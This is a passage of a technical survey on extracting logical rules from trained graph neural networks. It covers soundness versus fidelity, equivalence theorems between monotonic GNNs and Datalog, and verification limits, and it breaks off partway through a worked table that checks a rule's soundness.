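# Recovering logical rules from trained graph neural networks: methods, faithfulness checks and limits

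## Graph neural networks, logical rules and what makes a rule faithful

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that takes a graph as input and updates a vector of numbers at each node using the vectors of its neighbours. Engineers use GNNs to fill gaps in databases, recommend books, sort scientific papers by subject and predict whether a molecule is likely to cause mutations. What a GNN has learned is stored in matrices of weights, which people cannot read like sentences. Rule extraction attempts to restate the learned behaviour as if-then rules, such as "if a reader likes one novel by an author, recommend the author's other novels".

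A rule extracted from a network can describe that network incorrectly. Researchers call a rule faithful when its description is correct, but this can mean either that the rule has been proven to match the network on every possible input graph or that it matched on a measured percentage of a few hundred test cases.

### Facts, graphs and tasks

A knowledge graph is a set of facts about entities. The fact worksFor(ann, acme) links two entities and can be drawn as an arrow from ann to acme labelled worksFor. The fact Novel(theIdiot) concerns a single entity and becomes a label on that entity's node. Here worksFor and Novel are predicates, and ann, acme and theIdiot are constants.

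Real knowledge graphs are missing many facts, and a common task is to complete them. Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024), in *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules*, treat completion as a yes-or-no decision. The model is given the incomplete graph and a candidate fact, and must decide whether the fact belongs to the complete graph, which nobody has. Node classification assigns a label to each node, such as the subject of each paper in a citation network. Graph classification assigns one label to a whole graph, often a molecule with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges.

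Graph classification and node classification pose different problems for rule extraction. A ring of six carbon atoms occurs in thousands of molecules, so a rule can mention it, but one person's surroundings in a social network may never recur exactly. *GnnXemplar* (2025), which describes node classifiers by rules in plain language, reports that explanation methods built for graph classification performed poorly on nodes because exact copies of a subgraph are rare in real-world graphs.

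### From facts to vectors and back

A GNN works on numbers, so the facts must first be turned into vectors. In *From monotonic graph neural networks to datalog and back*, Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and colleagues (2026) use an encoding that neither adds nor loses information. Each constant becomes a node, and each two-place fact becomes a directed edge whose colour stands for the predicate. Each one-place predicate has a fixed position, or channel, in the node vectors, which is 1 if the predicate holds for the node's constant and 0 otherwise.

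The network then processes the graph in layers. In each layer a node v receives a new vector:

new(v) = σ( W · old(v) + Σ over c of Uᶜ · agg{ old(w) : there is a c-coloured edge from v to w } + b )

The matrix W holds the learned weights for the node's own previous vector. For each edge colour c, a matrix Uᶜ holds the learned weights for the neighbours that v reaches by edges of that colour. The bias b is a learned constant vector. The aggregation function agg combines the neighbours' vectors, however many there are, into one vector of fixed length. The activation function σ acts on each component separately; a common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. After one layer, a node's vector depends on its neighbours, after two layers also on their neighbours, and so on. After the last layer, the network predicts the fact for each channel whose component is at least some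 threshold t.

The choice of agg affects what information about a node's neighbours the GNN keeps. Sum aggregation counts, so ten neighbours with a property contribute ten times as much as one. Max aggregation keeps the largest value in each component, so ten such neighbours have the same effect as one. Mean aggregation divides the sum by the number of neighbours, so it reflects the proportion with the property. R-GCN, a popular GNN for knowledge graphs, includes a normalising constant that can be the neighbour count, computed afresh for every graph. Morris and colleagues fix this constant at 1 in their analysis, which leaves a plain sum.

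Under this encoding, a network that only relabels nodes cannot predict a missing worksFor fact, because that fact is an edge. The usual remedy is to add nodes for pairs of entities, with channels for the two-place predicates, and to translate a label on the node for (ann, acme) back into a fact about ann and acme. In one version that Tena Cucala and colleagues analyse, a pair gets a node only if the two entities already occur together in some fact, so the system can never connect two entities that no fact has joined before. This limit comes from the encoding and holds whatever the network's weights are. To distinguish the effects of the encoding from those of the network, the researchers write the encoding and decoding steps as separate rule programs that run before and after the network.

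### A network small enough to check by hand

Most of the ideas below fit on a network with a single layer:

score(x) = 0.5 if A(x) holds, plus 0.3 for each R-neighbour of x that has property B

The network predicts H(x) when the score is at least 1. An R-neighbour of x is any y for which R(x, y) is a fact. For example, A could mean "is a physicist", R "has written a paper with", B "has won a prize" and H "deserves a nomination". In the layer formula, W has weight 0.5 from channel A to channel H, the matrix for R-edges has weight 0.3 from B to H, all other weights and the bias are zero, agg is the sum, σ is ReLU and t is 1.

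A node with A and one B-neighbour scores 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, and the network does not predict H. With two B-neighbours, the node scores 1.1, and the network predicts H. A node without A needs four B-neighbours for the network to predict H, since three give a score of only 0.9 and four give 1.2.

With max aggregation instead, no number of B-neighbours would lift the score above 0.8, and the network would never predict H. With mean aggregation, adding a fact to the graph can remove a prediction. Suppose the threshold were 0.7. A node with A whose only neighbour has B scores 0.8, so the network predicts H. Adding a second neighbour without B lowers the mean to one half and the score to 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.65, so the network no longer predicts H. This cannot happen in the original network, because it uses a sum and has no negative weights.

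### Datalog rules

Datalog is a simple rule language from database theory. A Datalog rule has a body, which is a conjunction of atoms with variables, and a head, which is one atom. Tena Cucala and colleagues give this example for a recommender system that serves one reader:

Author(x, y1) ∧ Author(x, y2) ∧ Likes(y1) → Recommend(y2)

A rule applies when some substitution, an assignment of constants to all its variables, turns every body atom into a fact in the dataset. Suppose the dataset contains Author(dostoevsky, crimeAndPunishment), Author(dostoevsky, theIdiot) and Likes(crimeAndPunishment). Substituting dostoevsky for x, crimeAndPunishment for y1 and theIdiot for y2 satisfies the body, so the rule yields Recommend(theIdiot).

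The rule allows a second substitution, in which y1 and y2 stand for the same book. It then yields Recommend(crimeAndPunishment), a novel the reader already likes. To exclude this, the rule needs the condition y1 ≠ y2 in its body. Such inequalities matter a good deal for networks that count neighbours.

One round of rule application means trying every rule once with every possible substitution on the input facts and collecting the heads. Datalog systems normally feed the conclusions back in and repeat until nothing new appears. The comparison with GNNs uses a single round because one run of the network produces all its predictions at once. This restriction loses little, since Morris and colleagues prove that if the network predicts everything a rule derives in one round, then k successive runs of the network predict everything the rule derives in k rounds.

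Datalog rules without negation are monotonic, which means that adding facts to a dataset never removes a conclusion. A network that can lose predictions when facts are added, like the mean version above, therefore cannot match any set of such rules on all inputs.

### All graphs, or the graphs in a sample

Write P(D) for the facts that a rule set P derives from a dataset D in one round, and N(D) for the facts that a network N predicts on D. In the example only the H-facts count. Tena Cucala and colleagues define three relations between rules and network:

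- P is sound for N if P(D) ⊆ N(D) for every dataset D.
- P is complete for N if N(D) ⊆ P(D) for every dataset D.
- P is equivalent to N if it is both sound and complete, so that P(D) = N(D) for every dataset D.

"Every dataset" is meant literally and includes graphs that nobody will ever collect. That makes soundness hard to establish, but a single counterexample refutes it. Take a rule that looks reasonable for the small network, the one-neighbour rule:

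A(x) ∧ R(x, y) ∧ B(y) → H(x)

Put a for x and b for y, and the body becomes a dataset of three facts, A(a), R(a, b) and B(b). The network gives a the score 0.8 on this dataset and does not predict H(a). The rule derives H(a), so it is unsound. Morris and colleagues use substitutions as counterexamples in just this way. The two-neighbour rule fares better:

A(x) ∧ R(x, y) ∧ B(y) ∧ R(x, z) ∧ B(z) ∧ y ≠ z → H(x)

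The rule is sound because any node that satisfies this body scores at least 1.1, and further facts can only raise the score. Without y ≠ z, the rule would be unsound, because both variables could stand for b and the body would reduce to the three facts of the counterexample. The rule is still incomplete, because a node without A but with four B-neighbours also gets the prediction. Adding a second rule for that case gives an equivalent program.

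Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, measure fidelity as the percentage of test examples on which the extracted model, in their case a decision tree, agrees with the network. They distinguish it from accuracy, the percentage of test examples a model labels correctly. On a heart-disease dataset, their tree agreed with the network on 94.1% of test cases, while the tree's accuracy was 81.8% and the network's was 84.5%.

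The following table compares the small network with the two rules.

| Node | Score | Network | One-neighbour rule | Two-neighbour rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, no B-neighbour | 0.5 | no | no | no |
| A, one B-neighbour | 0.8 | no | H | no |
| A, two B-neighbours | 1.1 | H | H | H |
| no A, three B-neighbours | 0.9 | no | no | no |
| no A, four B-neighbours | 1.2 | H | no | no |

A test sample might contain 100 nodes, of which 40 have A and no B-neighbour, 50 have A and two B-neighbours, and 10 lack A and have three. The one-neighbour rule agrees with the network on all of them, so its fidelity is 100%. It is still unsound, because it derives a prediction that the network does not make for nodes with A and exactly one B-neighbour, and the sample contains none of these. If such nodes make up a fifth of a later sample and the rest stays in proportion, fidelity drops to 80%, though neither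 the rule nor the network has changed. A sound rule can also have low fidelity. On a sample in which half the nodes lack A and have four B-neighbours, the two-neighbour rule misses that half, yet it never derives anything that the network does not predict.

How much this matters depends on what the rules are for. In *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors*, a review of 132 extraction methods, Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues (2024) ask only that the extracted knowledge mirror the model on the domain it was trained for. This standard is sensible if the network will run only on similar graphs, but it is too weak for predicting what the network will do on unfamiliar ones. Another weakness of a fidelity score is that it depends on the mix of cases in the sample.

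Many explanation methods for GNNs highlight the edges that mattered for a prediction instead of producing rules, and "fidelity" means something different for these methods. *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* (2026), for example, reports two scores, fidelity+ and fidelity−. Fidelity+ measures how much deleting the highlighted edges changes the prediction, and fidelity− measures how much keeping only those edges changes it. Neither score can be compared with the agreement between a rule set and a network.

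### The world, the data and the network

The rule worksFor(x, y) ∧ basedIn(y, z) → livesIn(x, z) means that people live in the town where their employer is based. This is false in general, because some people commute from other towns, but it might hold for nineteen out of twenty people in a particular dataset. Determining whether a network trained on that dataset follows the rule requires examining the network itself. The network might instead have learned that people live where their colleagues live, which would give the same answer most of the time.

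Accurate predictions also do not show that a model uses a particular rule, even if that rule holds in its training data. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) describes what the statistician Leo Breiman named the Rashomon effect: for many tasks, several models have nearly the same predictive performance but rely on different features or structures.

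If experimenters label the 100 nodes above by the one-neighbour rule, the rule is true by construction and holds for every node in the data. The small network classifies all 100 nodes correctly, but it does not follow the rule, as a single graph with three facts shows.

A rule's soundness has no bearing on its truth. If a network has learned a spurious regularity, a sound rule will reproduce it, which is what someone auditing the network needs. In *Rule Extraction*, Zhou (2004) separated rule extraction *using* neural networks, where the network is a tool for learning about the world, from rule extraction *for* neural networks, where the aim is to understand the network. He argued that fidelity should play no part in judging the first kind of rule, and that accuracy should play no part in judging the second.

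### One prediction or the whole model

Suppose the small network predicts H(a) on some large graph and a user asks why. The answer is five facts, A(a), R(a, b), B(b), R(a, c) and B(c), which suffice for the prediction whatever else the graph contains. Replacing the constants with variables and adding the inequality gives the two-neighbour rule, which is sound on all graphs. An explanation of one prediction can thus hold on all graphs and still leave most of the network's behaviour undescribed. Here it leaves out every node that gets its prediction without A, and a description of the whole model has to cover those nodes too.

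Tena Cucala and colleagues have one algorithm that finds a sound rule behind a given prediction and another that computes an equivalent program for the entire network. Other methods tend to lose the guarantee when they move from single predictions to the whole network. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) studies a simplified type of graph network. Its explanations of single nodes come with guarantees, but its global rules "carry no explicit sufficiency certificate". The paper supports the global rules with measured fidelity instead, reporting 90.7% with 77 rules on the citation network Cora and 99.9% with 31 rules on another, PubMed.

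### Reading the weights or fitting the outputs

Methods for extracting rules from a network either analyse its weights or treat it as a black box and fit rules to its outputs on many inputs. Ciatto and colleagues call the first kind decompositional and the second pedagogical, and count nearly half of the methods in their review as pedagogical. A pedagogical method works, in principle, for any classifier, while a decompositional method has to suit the type of model it analyses.

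The distinction dates from the 1990s, when the networks took a fixed list of features as input, not a graph. Early methods searched through candidate rules and tested each against the network. With n yes-or-no features there are 3ⁿ possible conjunctions, since each feature can appear plain, negated or not at all, so the search quickly becomes impractical. Craven and Shavlik (1994), in *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, proposed treating extraction as a learning problem, in which rules are learned from the network's outputs. Their later algorithm TREPAN, the source of the heart-disease figures above, grows a decision tree in this way and can query the network any number of times. It generates new inputs for these queries by drawing each feature's value from that feature's distribution in the training data. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey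 and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, classified the growing number of methods in a taxonomy that Tickle, Andrews and colleagues (1998), in *The truth will come to light*, call ADT after its inventors' initials. Duch, in the tutorial *Understanding the data*, lists properties that distinguish such methods, including "translucency", meaning whether a method analyses individual nodes of the network or only its overall function, and the quality of the rules, with fidelity and accuracy as separate items.

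Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, already called a rule valid if it correctly describes the network in every case that matches its conditions, which is the same property as soundness. His example is a network with five yes-or-no inputs, the weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and a constant of −9. It outputs yes when the total is above zero. The rule "x1 and x2 and not x5" is valid, because 6 + 4 − 9 = 1 and the two inputs it leaves open cannot lower the total. Without "not x5", the total can fall to −3, so the shorter rule is invalid.

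Validity was harder to test in networks with hidden layers. By Craven's account, a method that Saito and Nakano published in 1988 considered only combinations of features that occurred in the training data, so it could accept rules that were too general. Gallant's test calculated the full range of values each unit could take under the rule's conditions. It never accepted an invalid rule, but it sometimes failed to confirm valid ones. In *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, Thrun (1995) used linear programming to tighten these ranges and could confirm more valid rules. Many methods that translated a network unit by unit assumed that every hidden unit behaves like an on-off switch. If a unit uses intermediate values, the translation can be wrong even though it is derived from the weights.

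Craven points out that finitely many rules can always describe one of these older networks exactly if its features and classes are discrete, because it then has only finitely many possible inputs. The one with five inputs has 32. A GNN, however, can take infinitely many different graphs as input. A node can have any number of neighbours, and a sum over them can grow without limit, whereas a Datalog rule mentions a fixed number of variables. It is therefore not obvious that a finite rule set could match a GNN on every graph, and showing this for a given class of networks requires a proof.

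## Theorems on which graph networks are equivalent to rules

Unlimited sums and negative weights are two reasons why an ordinary GNN seems a poor match for Datalog. Suppose the small network also subtracted 0.3 for each R-neighbour with a property C. A node with A and two B-neighbours would score 1.1, and the network would predict H. Adding a neighbour with property C would lower the score to 0.8, and the network would no longer predict H. This cannot happen in a Datalog program without negation, because adding facts to such a program never removes a conclusion.

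With sums, small weights make the rules long. If each B-neighbour added 0.001 instead of 0.3, a node without A would need a thousand such neighbours, and the rule would need a thousand variables for them. In a network with several layers, the numbers that go into a sum are themselves the results of sums, which makes the necessary number of variables even harder to limit.

Both difficulties disappear for a restricted class of networks. *Explainable GNN-Based Models over Knowledge Graphs* (Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and colleagues, 2022) proved this for networks that aggregate with max. *On the Correspondence Between Monotonic Max-Sum GNNs and Datalog* (Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to sums, and a 2026 article by Tena Cucala and colleagues contains revised proofs.

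### The monotonic class

A monotonic max-sum GNN meets four conditions:

- In every layer, all entries of the matrices W and Uᶜ are zero or positive. Biases can be negative.
- Each layer aggregates with max-k-sum, which adds up the k largest values in each channel. The number k can be infinite and can differ between layers.
- The activation function σ never decreases as its input grows, never gives a negative output and has no upper bound.
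- The network predicts a fact exactly when the final value in that fact's channel is at least a fixed threshold t.

With k = 1, max-k-sum is the maximum, and with k infinite it is the ordinary sum. With k = 3, the max-k-sum of 5, 2, 2 and 1 is 9. A network with k = 1 in every layer is a monotonic max GNN. ReLU satisfies the condition on σ. Sigmoid does not, because its values stay below 1, and ELU does not, because it gives negative outputs for negative inputs. Mean aggregation, which can lose predictions, is also excluded. The small network in its original form meets all four conditions.

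The class from 2022 is limited to max aggregation but allows σ to be bounded, so it includes networks with sigmoid activations. Neither class contains the other.

Tena Cucala and colleagues prove that every monotonic max-sum GNN has an equivalent Datalog program and that an algorithm can compute this program from the network's parameters. The program may need inequalities in its rule bodies.

The conditions apply to the trained network, so developers have to enforce them during training, for example by setting negative weights to zero as they arise. Zeroing the negative weights of a finished network would produce a different network, and the program would describe the new one. The theorem does not cover R-GCNs with the usual unrestricted weights.

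### Renaming constants and adding facts

The proof starts from a property of Datalog programs whose rules contain no constants. If you rename the constants in a dataset, giving no two the same name, and then add any facts, such a program still derives all its earlier conclusions under the new names. Tena Cucala and colleagues show that monotonic max-sum GNNs have the same property, which they call monotonicity under injective homomorphisms. A homomorphism maps constants so that every fact of one dataset becomes a fact of another, and it is injective if it never maps two constants to the same one.

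Let D be the original dataset and D′ the renamed and extended one. The claim, proved layer by layer, is that each component of a node's vector in D is at most the same component for its counterpart in D′. This holds for the input vectors because a 1 in D stays 1 in D′, while a 0 either stays 0 or becomes 1.

Now suppose the claim holds after some layer. In D′ the node has at least as many neighbours as before, because distinct neighbours stay distinct, and their values are at least as large. Multiplying by non-negative weights and applying an activation function that never decreases both preserve this order, so the claim holds after the next layer. After the last layer, any value that reached the threshold in D also reaches it in D′.

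Because of this property, a computer can test whether a rule is sound. To test a rule, one replaces the variables in its body with constants and runs the network on the resulting facts. If the network predicts the rule's head from these facts, it also predicts it on every graph that contains a copy of them. A rule has only finitely many substitutions that differ by more than the names of the constants, so a finite number of runs can determine whether the rule is sound on all datasets.

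### A cap on the neighbours that matter

In the small network, four B-neighbours are enough for the prediction H, and additional ones cannot change it. Max-4-sum could therefore replace the sum without changing any prediction. A node with A and ten B-neighbours would score 1.7 instead of 3.5, but both scores are above the threshold of 1.

Tena Cucala and colleagues prove that every layer of a monotonic max-sum GNN has such a cap. They start at the last layer and work backwards, using this formula:

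cap = ⌈(β − b) / (w · ε)⌉

Here w is the smallest positive weight in the layer, b is its smallest bias, and ε is the smallest positive value that any channel of any node can have just before the layer. β is the smallest natural number for which σ(β) reaches a target, which for the last layer is the threshold t. The brackets mean rounding up. If the result is negative, the cap is zero, and if the layer already has a smaller k, it keeps that k.

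For the small network, w = 0.3, b = 0, ε = 1 and β = 1, so the cap is 1/0.3 rounded up, which is 4. With a bias of −0.5, it would be 5. The formula can give a larger cap than necessary. For example, if t were 1.05, β would be 2 and the cap 7, although four B-neighbours already give 1.2, which is above t. The proof still holds because it only needs some finite cap.

For each earlier layer, the target is (β − b)/w, computed from the next layer. A single value that large is enough to reach the next layer's target, even through the smallest positive weight. Capping the sums may lower some values but never raises any, and the proof shows that any lowered value still meets its target. The caps therefore leave the predictions unchanged.

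The formula assumes that a smallest positive value ε exists. A network that sums over neighbours can produce infinitely many values, and an infinite set of positive numbers may have no smallest member, as with 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. Tena Cucala and colleagues prove that ε exists by showing that only finitely many of the possible values lie below any given bound. In the small network, the only possible scores below 1 are 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9.

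The proof of this step relies on σ having no upper bound. A sigmoid would map infinitely many different sums to values between 0 and 1, so infinitely many values could lie below 1.

An algorithm finds ε by listing the possible values of a channel in increasing order. It starts with a node that has no neighbours and repeatedly tries the smallest changes that raise the value. The algorithm always stops, but its worst-case running time is unknown.

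The cap depends only on the network's parameters. A graph can contain a node with a million neighbours, and the cap stays the same.

### From a prediction to a rule

Suppose the capped network predicts H(a) on some dataset. The final vector of a depends on its previous vector and, for each edge colour and each channel, on a limited number of neighbours. The vectors of those neighbours also depend on a limited number of their own neighbours, so in a network with L layers, all the facts that contribute to the prediction lie within L steps of a.

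These facts become the body of a rule. The constant a becomes the variable x, and each contributing neighbour gets a new variable, even if its constant has already appeared. The body also includes an inequality between two variables when they stand for different neighbours whose values the network added together. The resulting body is a tree with x as its root. Every two-place atom leads from a variable to one of its children, and inequalities occur only between children of the same parent.

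The rule derives H(a) on the original dataset. It is also sound, because any other match for its body gives values at least as large as those that led to the prediction.

Such a tree has depth at most L, and the number of children at any variable has a bound that depends on the cap and on the numbers of layers, colours and channels. With a fixed list of predicates, only finitely many rules fit within these limits, apart from differences in variable names. The equivalent program consists of all the sound rules among these, plus a rule of the form R(x, y) → R(x, y) for each edge colour, since the network leaves edges unchanged. The program is complete because every prediction the network makes follows from one of these rules.

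The list of candidates grows exponentially with the number of channels and doubly exponentially with the number of layers. Tena Cucala and colleagues describe listing them all as "mainly of theoretical interest" for networks with sums, and develop faster methods for networks with max.

The program runs for a single round and its rules have limited depth, so it cannot express whether a path of any length connects two nodes (reachability). The network cannot compute this in one run either.

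### The program for the small network

The small network has one layer, one edge colour and three channels, for A, B and H. With a cap of 4, the general bound allows rule bodies with up to twelve neighbours, because each of the three channels could in principle draw on four neighbours of its own. Most of the sound rules within this limit are redundant. For instance, a rule that requires A and three B-neighbours is sound, but wherever it applies, the two-neighbour rule applies as well. After removing such rules, two are left for H. One is the two-neighbour rule itself, and the other requires four B-neighbours but not A:

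R(x, y1) ∧ B(y1) ∧ R(x, y2) ∧ B(y2) ∧ R(x, y3) ∧ B(y3) ∧ R(x, y4) ∧ B(y4) ∧ (y1, y2, y3, y4 all different) → H(x)

The words in brackets stand for six inequalities. A node's score depends only on whether it has A and how many B-neighbours it has, so the inequalities cover every case, and the two rules make the same H-predictions as the network on every graph.

### Why sums need inequalities and max does not

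The small network predicts H(a) on the dataset A(a), R(a, b), B(b), R(a, c), B(c). Replacing c with b everywhere merges the two neighbours into one, which lowers the score from 1.1 to 0.8, and the network no longer predicts H(a). A Datalog rule without inequalities that derives H(a) before the merger still derives it afterwards, because its body still matches. Therefore, no Datalog program without inequalities can be equivalent to the small network.

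Mergers of this kind cannot lower the largest value in any channel, because the merged node has all the facts that either neighbour had. Tena Cucala and colleagues prove that a monotonic max GNN keeps its predictions under every homomorphism, including those that merge constants. Each maximum comes from a single neighbour, so a rule body needs only one variable for each colour and channel and does not have to count neighbours.

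Suppose the small network used max and had a threshold of 0.7. A node with A and at least one B-neighbour would score 0.8, and no other node would score more than 0.5, so the network would be equivalent to the one-neighbour rule, A(x) ∧ R(x, y) ∧ B(y) → H(x). This rule is unsound for the original network. With a sum and the same threshold, the program would need a further rule for nodes with three B-neighbours, since such nodes score 0.9 even without A.

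In the other direction, Tena Cucala and colleagues prove that every Datalog program made of tree-like rules without inequalities has an equivalent monotonic max GNN, and they show how to build it. To encode the one-neighbour rule, for example, a channel gives weight 1 to A at the node itself and weight 1 to B at its R-neighbours, with a bias of −1. If both conditions hold, ReLU gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Otherwise it gives 0.

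The full construction uses a separate channel for each tree-like rule body up to a given depth and builds deeper bodies from shallower ones, layer by layer. The last layer predicts a fact if the body of at least one rule for that fact holds. Programs of depth d need d + 2 layers.

The number of channels grows extremely fast. For one edge colour, three one-place predicates, depth 2 and a branching parameter of 2, the paper's upper bound is 8²⁴, or about 5 × 10²¹, channels. The theorem thus establishes which rule sets a monotonic max GNN can represent, but not whether training would find suitable weights.

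Nobody has proved a matching converse for sums. The 2026 article leaves open whether a smaller class of Datalog rules would be enough for monotonic max-sum GNNs.

### What the encoding puts out of reach

These theorems concern the network, but the encoding adds further limits. In the direct encoding, each constant becomes a node and each two-place fact becomes an edge, and a node's vector depends only on the nodes its outgoing edges lead to. This affects the rule that recommends other novels by an author the reader likes.

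The Author edges run from the writer to the novels. If nothing else is known about *The Idiot*, its node has no outgoing edges and an all-zero vector, so the network's output for it depends only on the biases. If that output reaches the threshold, monotonicity implies that the output for every constant in every dataset does too. Under this encoding, the rule is therefore sound only for a monotonic network that recommends every constant, including the writer.

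Adding edges in the opposite direction solves this. If we add a fact writtenBy(y2, x) for each Author(x, y2), a two-layer network can follow the path from the novel to its author and on to the other novels.

The encoding that Tena Cucala and colleagues used in 2022 has undirected edges, so it avoids this problem. But it gives a pair of constants a node only if some fact already joins them. As a result, in the rules that describe such a network, any rule with head R(x, y) has at least one body atom that contains both x and y.

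This puts transitivity out of reach:

R(x, y) ∧ R(y, z) → R(x, z)

On a dataset that contains only R(a, b) and R(b, c), no node exists for the pair (a, c), so the network cannot predict R(a, c). The transitivity rule is therefore unsound for every network that uses this encoding. The same is true of the rule that people live in the town where their employer is based. If ann works for acme and acme is based in Leeds, but no fact connects ann to Leeds, the network cannot predict that she lives there.

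Requiring an additional fact such as bornIn(x, z) would give the pair a node, but the theorem would still exclude the rule. The theorem allows only tree-like rule bodies, and the person, the employer and the town would form a triangle. A tree-like body can require that ann works for some firm and that some firm is based in Leeds, but it cannot require the two firms to be the same.

An alternative is to create a node for every pair of constants. Tena Cucala and colleagues point out that this allows more facts to be derived, but that the gain comes from the encoding, not the GNN. The encoding also scales poorly, since 10,000 entities have 100 million ordered pairs. Transitivity remains inexpressible if each pair node is linked only to its two members and to the reversed pair.

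For example, suppose six entities a1 to a6 form a ring, each with an R-fact to the next. One round of the transitivity rule derives R(a1, a3) but not R(a1, a4). All six entities have identical surroundings, and no fact directly links a1 with a3 or a1 with a4 in either direction. Every layer therefore gives the nodes for these two pairs the same vector, so the network predicts both facts or neither.

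Other ways of linking the pairs do better. In 2019 Christopher Morris, Ritzert and others introduced k-GNNs, whose nodes stand for groups of k vertices of an ordinary undirected graph. Tena Cucala and colleagues analyse a variant with k = 2, in which an edge links the pair (x, y) to the pair (x, z) whenever y and z are adjacent, and each pair's label records whether its two vertices are adjacent. If a two-step path runs from x to z through y, the pair (x, z) therefore has a neighbour (x, y) whose label records that x and y are adjacent. The encoding program that creates these labels needs negation, because some labels record that an edge is missing.

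### Negative weights and Datalog with negation

*Bridging Max Graph Neural Networks and Datalog with Negation* (Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau, 2024) drops the requirement of non-negative weights. Its theorem covers every GNN that aggregates with max, with any weights and any activation function, and allows classification rules other than a threshold. The equivalent programs use Datalog with negation, in which a rule's body can contain a condition such as not P(x), which holds when P(x) is absent from the dataset.

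Suppose a network scores 0.5 for a node with A, subtracts 0.3 if at least one R-neighbour has C, and predicts H at a threshold of 0.4. It predicts H for nodes that have A and no C-neighbour. Three rules, applied for two rounds, do the same:

R(x, y) ∧ C(y) → HasC(x)

A(x) → A′(x)

A′(x) ∧ not HasC(x) → H(x)

The first round finds the nodes with a C-neighbour and copies the A-facts to the auxiliary predicate A′. The copy is needed because each round keeps only the facts that the rules derive from the previous round. The second round derives H.

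The general construction works because each layer can produce only finitely many values, no matter how large the graph is. This is because all input values are 0 or 1, and a maximum over neighbours is always one of their values, or 0 if there are none. The program has an auxiliary predicate for every combination of layer, channel and possible value. Its rules compute each node's new value from its old values and the largest values among its neighbours. A rule checks that a value is the largest by requiring that some neighbour has it and, using negation, that no neighbour has a larger one. For a network with L layers, the program runs for L + 2 rounds, one for each layer plus one each for encoding and decoding.

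The number of input combinations is finite but can be very large. With three channels and one edge colour, the first layer has up to 64 combinations, so each channel can have up to 65 values if 0 is counted separately. The second layer would then have up to 65⁶ combinations, about 75 billion. For this reason, Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau also provide a method that extracts only the rules needed for a single prediction.

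If the network is monotonic, all the negated atoms can be removed. Without them, a rule may use a neighbour whose value is not the largest and compute too low a value for the node. In a monotonic network, this never causes a false prediction, and the program also derives the correct value. The remaining rules then unfold into an ordinary Datalog program that needs only one round.

When a rule contains a negation such as "not HasC(x)", its prediction depends on a fact being absent from the dataset. In an incomplete knowledge graph, that fact may still be true, and adding it can make the prediction disappear. The rules describe this behaviour correctly, but a user who reads "has no C-neighbour" as a statement about the world could be misled.

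### Other logics and the limits of verification

None of these theorems covers networks that combine sums with negative weights, and some of these networks have no equivalent finite rule set. For example, suppose a network adds 1 for each B-neighbour, subtracts 1 for each C-neighbour and predicts H when the total is at least 1. It then predicts H exactly when a node has more B-neighbours than C-neighbours. A finite set of rules applied for a fixed number of rounds can count only up to some limit, even if the rules use negation. For a large enough n, it cannot distinguish a node with n + 1 B-neighbours and n C-neighbours from a node with n + 1 of each, but the network predicts H only for the first.

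Several groups have used more expressive logics to describe larger classes of GNNs. Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau trace this work to Barceló, Kostylev and colleagues, who proved in 2020 that every GNN whose behaviour first-order logic can express is equivalent to a formula of ALCQ. This logic describes a node by its properties and by how many neighbours of a certain kind it has. The small network's formula would be "has A and at least two B-neighbours, or has at least four B-neighbours".

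This result gives the form of a network's first-order description if one exists, but it does not establish that a particular trained network has one. For monotonic networks, the Datalog theorems guarantee that a description exists and provide a way to compute it. ALCQ formulas can also contain negation, which the Datalog programs for monotonic networks never require.

Huang and colleagues proved a similar theorem in 2023 for a slightly different kind of GNN. In the same year Grohe showed that, under mild restrictions, a logic with counting terms can describe GNNs in general. In 2024 Benedikt and colleagues showed that networks whose activation functions are bounded and made of straight-line pieces correspond to formulas of a logic based on Presburger arithmetic, the arithmetic of whole numbers with addition but without multiplication. Such a logic can compare the number of B-neighbours with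 the number of C-neighbours, for example. The correspondence does not cover networks that use ReLU, because ReLU has no upper bound.

In *Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2023) proved a limit on verifying GNNs that assign a label to a whole graph. If input graphs can be arbitrarily large, no algorithm can decide, for every such network and specification, whether some valid input graph leads to an output that meets the specification. They also proved that verification is possible for networks that label nodes, provided that the number of neighbours a node can have is limited in advance.

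The impossibility result does not extend to monotonic max-sum GNNs, because the problem can be solved for this narrower class using the equivalent program. For example, a monotonic max-sum GNN predicts H on at least one graph exactly when its program contains a rule with head H. The cap on neighbours serves the same purpose as the limit set in advance in Sälzer and Lange's positive result, but it follows from the network's weights and does not restrict the graphs.

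## Extracting rules that are proved sound

The equivalence theorems guarantee that a monotonic GNN has a matching Datalog program, but many questions about the network can be answered with only a small part of that program. An engineer may want to know whether a recommender follows a particular rule, or why it recommended a particular book. Tena Cucala and colleagues give an algorithm for each of these questions and a third for extracting the whole program. All three use the same test for soundness.

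### Checking one rule

The soundness check replaces the variables in a rule's body with constants and runs the network on each resulting dataset. These must include datasets in which two variables share a constant, unless the rule's inequalities forbid this. The rule is sound if and only if the network predicts the rule's head on every dataset.

Recall that the small network gives a node 0.5 for having A plus 0.3 for each B-neighbour, and predicts H at a score of 1. Take the two-neighbour rule without its inequality:

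A(x) ∧ R(x, y) ∧ B(y) ∧ R(x, z) ∧ B(z) → H(x)

Three variables and three constants allow 27 replacements. The names of the constants make no difference to the network, which leaves five cases:

| Variables that share a constant | Dataset | Score of a | Predicts H(a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | A(a), R(a, b), B(b), R(a, c), B(c) | 1.1 | yes |
| x and y | A(a), R(a, a), B(a), R(a, c), B(c) | 1.1 | yes |
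| x and z | A(a), R(a, b), B(b), R(a, a), B(a) | 1.1 | yes |
| y and z | A(a), R(a, b), B(b) | 0.8 | no |
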